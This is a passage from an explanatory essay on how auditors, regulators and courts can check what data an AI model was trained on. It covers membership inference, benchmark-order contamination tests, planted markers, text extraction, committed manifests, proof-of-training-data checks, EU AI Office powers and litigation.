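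A developer could also hide its use of a text by rewording it before training. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on paraphrases that kept the original meaning. Detection fell sharply, though some signal remained in certain settings. Rewording trillions of words would be expensive, but a developer worried about a few thousand books could afford to reword those.

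Membership inference can still help an auditor decide where to look, but it is too weak to support a claim that a model was trained on one particular ordinary document. A negative result is also no reason to trust a manifest.

### Testing the order of the questions

Two other methods control false positives much better because each uses an arbitrary choice that a model could not predict without training on the data. One uses the order of the questions in a published benchmark.

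If the order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the benchmark has no reason to prefer it. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, compare the model's probability for the questions in their published order with its probability for shuffled versions. If m is the number of shuffled versions and b is the number that receive a higher probability than the published one, the p-value is:

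p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If Alder gives the published order of its mathematics test a higher probability than all 99 shuffled versions, the p-value is 1/100. An uncontaminated model would do this only 1% of the time. A faster version divides the test into blocks, compares the published order with shuffled orders within each block, and combines the differences.

Oren and colleagues put ten test sets into the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model to see how many copies the test needs. They detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In further experiments, they found that the threshold was around four copies. They found little evidence of contamination when they checked four public models for eight benchmarks.

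By contrast, *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports signs of contamination on multilingual benchmarks in all but one of the models tested. Those models may have trained on the tests, but the method also gives false alarms if the published order follows a pattern, such as numbered questions or similar questions grouped together. Benchmark makers could prevent these false alarms by shuffling the questions before release and saying so.

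The order test finds only questions that the developer copied together and in order. It would miss the questions that Xu and colleagues found scattered through blog posts and research papers, and it can't detect reworded questions. A clean result therefore can't replace an overlap table.

### Planting a marker

Authors and benchmark makers can also make an arbitrary choice of their own. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the code of its web pages. It gives a lawyer the full list and the chosen string, so that nobody can change the choice later. When Alder is released, the newspaper has the model score all 1,000 strings.

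If Alder never trained on the marker, the chosen string is as likely as any other to be near the top. The false-positive rate for a string that ranks in the top k of N is therefore:

false-positive rate ≤ k / N

A top-ten rank would occur by chance at most 1% of the time. This guarantee doesn't require a reference model or any knowledge of Alder's training data, and it holds as long as the draw was random and nobody copied the marker into other texts.

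It is difficult to make the model learn the marker. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) looked for random-looking codes already in the training data of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a marker may need up to 1,000 repetitions, which deduplication could remove. Slightly different copies are more likely to survive deduplication. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), changing 4 tokens in each 100-token copy lowered the detection AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87.

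A newspaper can put a marker on thousands of pages, but a novelist can't realistically repeat one a thousand times in a single book. Markers also can't help with works already in circulation.

Markers are more useful in new benchmarks, but *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that four widely used benchmarks, ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, have none. The paper also recommends setting aside a random share of the questions before release. Auditors could then compare the published questions with unpublished ones of the same kind, which would give them the matched texts that membership inference usually lacks.

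A third option is to spread the marker through the wording. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) uses a language model to reword each question while favouring tokens (words or parts of words) from a secret half of the vocabulary. Models got similar scores on the original and reworded versions of ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, even when 80% of the tokens came from the favoured half.

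### Getting the text back out

The most persuasive outside evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. The tester gives the model a short prompt, often the start of the passage, and compares the continuation with the original. Zhang, Das and colleagues consider this sound evidence if the passage is long (for example, 50 tokens), hard to guess and not given away by the prompt. OpenAI used a similar approach when it got other companies' models to recite fixes from SWE-bench Verified.

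Extraction shows that the passage was in the training data, but not where the developer got it. A famous paragraph may have come from a book, a review or a page of quotations. A rightsholder therefore needs more than one extracted paragraph to show that the developer copied a whole pirated book.

Failure to extract a text from a model is very weak evidence that the text wasn't in its training data. Of the 1,000 texts that scored highest on Hayes and colleagues' test, 713 had been in the training data, but even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to answer an author's complaint by showing that its model can't reproduce her book.

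### Fixing the manifest before training

An auditor with access to the developer's records can do much more. The simplest safeguard is for the developer to commit to a manifest before training starts. The developer's software fingerprints every document, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one short code remains. The developer then gives the auditor the dated code. If anyone later adds, removes or changes a row in the manifest, recomputing the code will give a different result.

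With this arrangement, called a Merkle tree, the developer can also prove that one document was on a list of 15 billion by revealing only about 34 other fingerprints, which take up roughly one kilobyte. The auditor combines them with the document's own fingerprint and checks that the result matches the original code.

A commitment prevents the developer from rewriting the manifest after a lawsuit starts. It doesn't show that the manifest was complete or that the developer used the documents it lists to train Alder. To check those things, somebody has to connect the data to the finished model.

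### Proof of training data

Repeating the whole training run would make that connection, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that a regulator doing this for every model would need as much computing power as all the original training runs. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper check. The developer hands over the training data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor then takes four steps:

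1. Recompute the seed that fixed the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
2. Take about 1% of the documents from each stretch of training, and check that the next checkpoint predicts them unusually well. Models fit recent training text especially closely, so a fake checkpoint usually fails.
3. Look for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints.
4. Retrain the suspicious stretches, plus a few random ones, and compare the results with the saved checkpoints.

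The seed comes from the fingerprints of the documents:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

H is the fingerprint function, ∘ joins codes end to end, and r is a random number the developer chooses. Changing one character in one document changes the seed and therefore the entire training order. Without this rule, a dishonest developer could search for starting weights or a data order that made a false dataset appear to lead to the real model.

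Choi and colleagues estimate that the new tests, without retraining, use 1.3% as much compute as the original training. In their main experiment, checkpoints divided the training of a 124-million-parameter model into 18 segments, so retraining one segment would add about 5.6%.

In that experiment, Choi and colleagues could detect undisclosed computer code equal to 5% of the data in one stretch, or about 25 million tokens. A novel of 150,000 tokens is less than a hundredth of that. They acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions and so can't yet find copyright violations. It is more likely to detect a large omission. Five million pirated books of that length would contain 750 billion tokens, or 7.5% of a 10-trillion-token training run. If the developer had spread them evenly through the run, retraining a few random stretches would probably reveal that something was missing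 from the manifest.

The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of that data during training, so the developer can't fingerprint it in advance. This gap is bigger than it was in 2023, since developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in post-training. The auditor also needs suitable hardware and access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Fully open models such as OPEN-1B avoid the secrecy problem.

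In theory, a cryptographic proof could show that a developer performed the entire computation correctly, but Choi and colleagues rejected this in 2023 as impractically slow. Alternatively, a secure chip can sign a statement of which program it ran, and that program can record the fingerprints of the data it read and the weights it produced. An auditor would then compare the weights' fingerprint with that of the model on sale, to check that the record belongs to that model. The auditor would have to trust the chip's maker, and the signature wouldn't show whether the developer had described the data correctly.

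### The EU AI Office's powers

A regulator can demand records that a developer would never give an outside researcher. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

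Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models, received extra questions. Mätzler describes the supervision before August as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that the office now expects developers to be ready.

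These powers are much narrower for training data than they sound. The European Commission says the office will check whether a developer filled in the public summary correctly, but will not make a "work-by-work assessment". The office could ask OpenAI about the domain names missing from its summary for GPT-6 Astra, but it won't tell a novelist whether OpenAI used her book. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

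Even a thorough document request can miss an omission if the AI Office doesn't know what to ask for, but people inside the company may know what was left out. The Office has launched a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool. An engineer who remembers an unlisted book collection could reveal more than a statistical test.

A developer that released a model before 2 August 2025 may leave information out of the summary if recovering it would take disproportionate effort. The developer must still identify and explain each gap.

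### Inspection in a lawsuit

Courts can examine details that the AI Office avoids. Ertan and colleagues note that the 2025 fair-use ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model's behaviour. Such evidence can reveal, for example, that a developer downloaded books it never used for training, which no test of the model would find.

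Ertan and colleagues designed their study for a judge who can't see the training data, because the data may remain unavailable even in litigation. This worry is reasonable, but training data is sometimes disclosed. The plaintiffs' lawyers in *Bartz* received the downloaded files, and other courts have used protective orders to keep training data confidential during a case.

An inspection depends on the copy that the developer provides, so the experts need to know which model and training stages it covers and whether the developer has deleted anything. If the developer committed to a manifest before training, the experts can recompute the manifest's code and confirm that they have the same documents. They also need their own way to search, because a search tool supplied by the developer could miss edited versions of a document, by accident or by design.

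Litigation is too slow and expensive to be the normal way of checking documentation. Its findings may also stay confidential, and a settlement can end the case before anyone tests the disputed claims in public.

### Matching the check to the record

For most oversight purposes, the auditor can repeat the work behind one particular claim.

| Record | Main check |
|---|---|
| Table of benchmark overlaps | Rerun the search on the training text, with some planted questions to test the search tool |
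| Error rate of a safety filter | Run the same filter on dangerous documents that the developer hasn't seen |
| Composition by language or region | Draw new samples from before and after filtering, and count again |
| List of works for payment | Let owners challenge missing or incorrect entries |

For each of the first three rows, the auditor should also confirm that the data was used to train the released model. Otherwise, the developer could pass a search for test questions by supplying an older, cleaner dataset.

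A payment list needs a different kind of check because small errors matter to the people they affect. If a list of 500,000 works is 99% complete, about 5,000 works are missing, though an auditor might still call the list accurate. Random checks of the listed works would never find the missing ones.

Copyright owners are most likely to notice that a work is missing from the list. A novelist whose book isn't listed should be able to submit the text to an independent body, which would search the developer's records for exact and edited copies. If it found her book, the developer would correct the list and pay her. If it didn't, she would need to know which datasets, training stages and dates the search had covered, so she could decide whether to appeal. She should not have to prove through membership inference that the model trained on her book before the body agrees to search.
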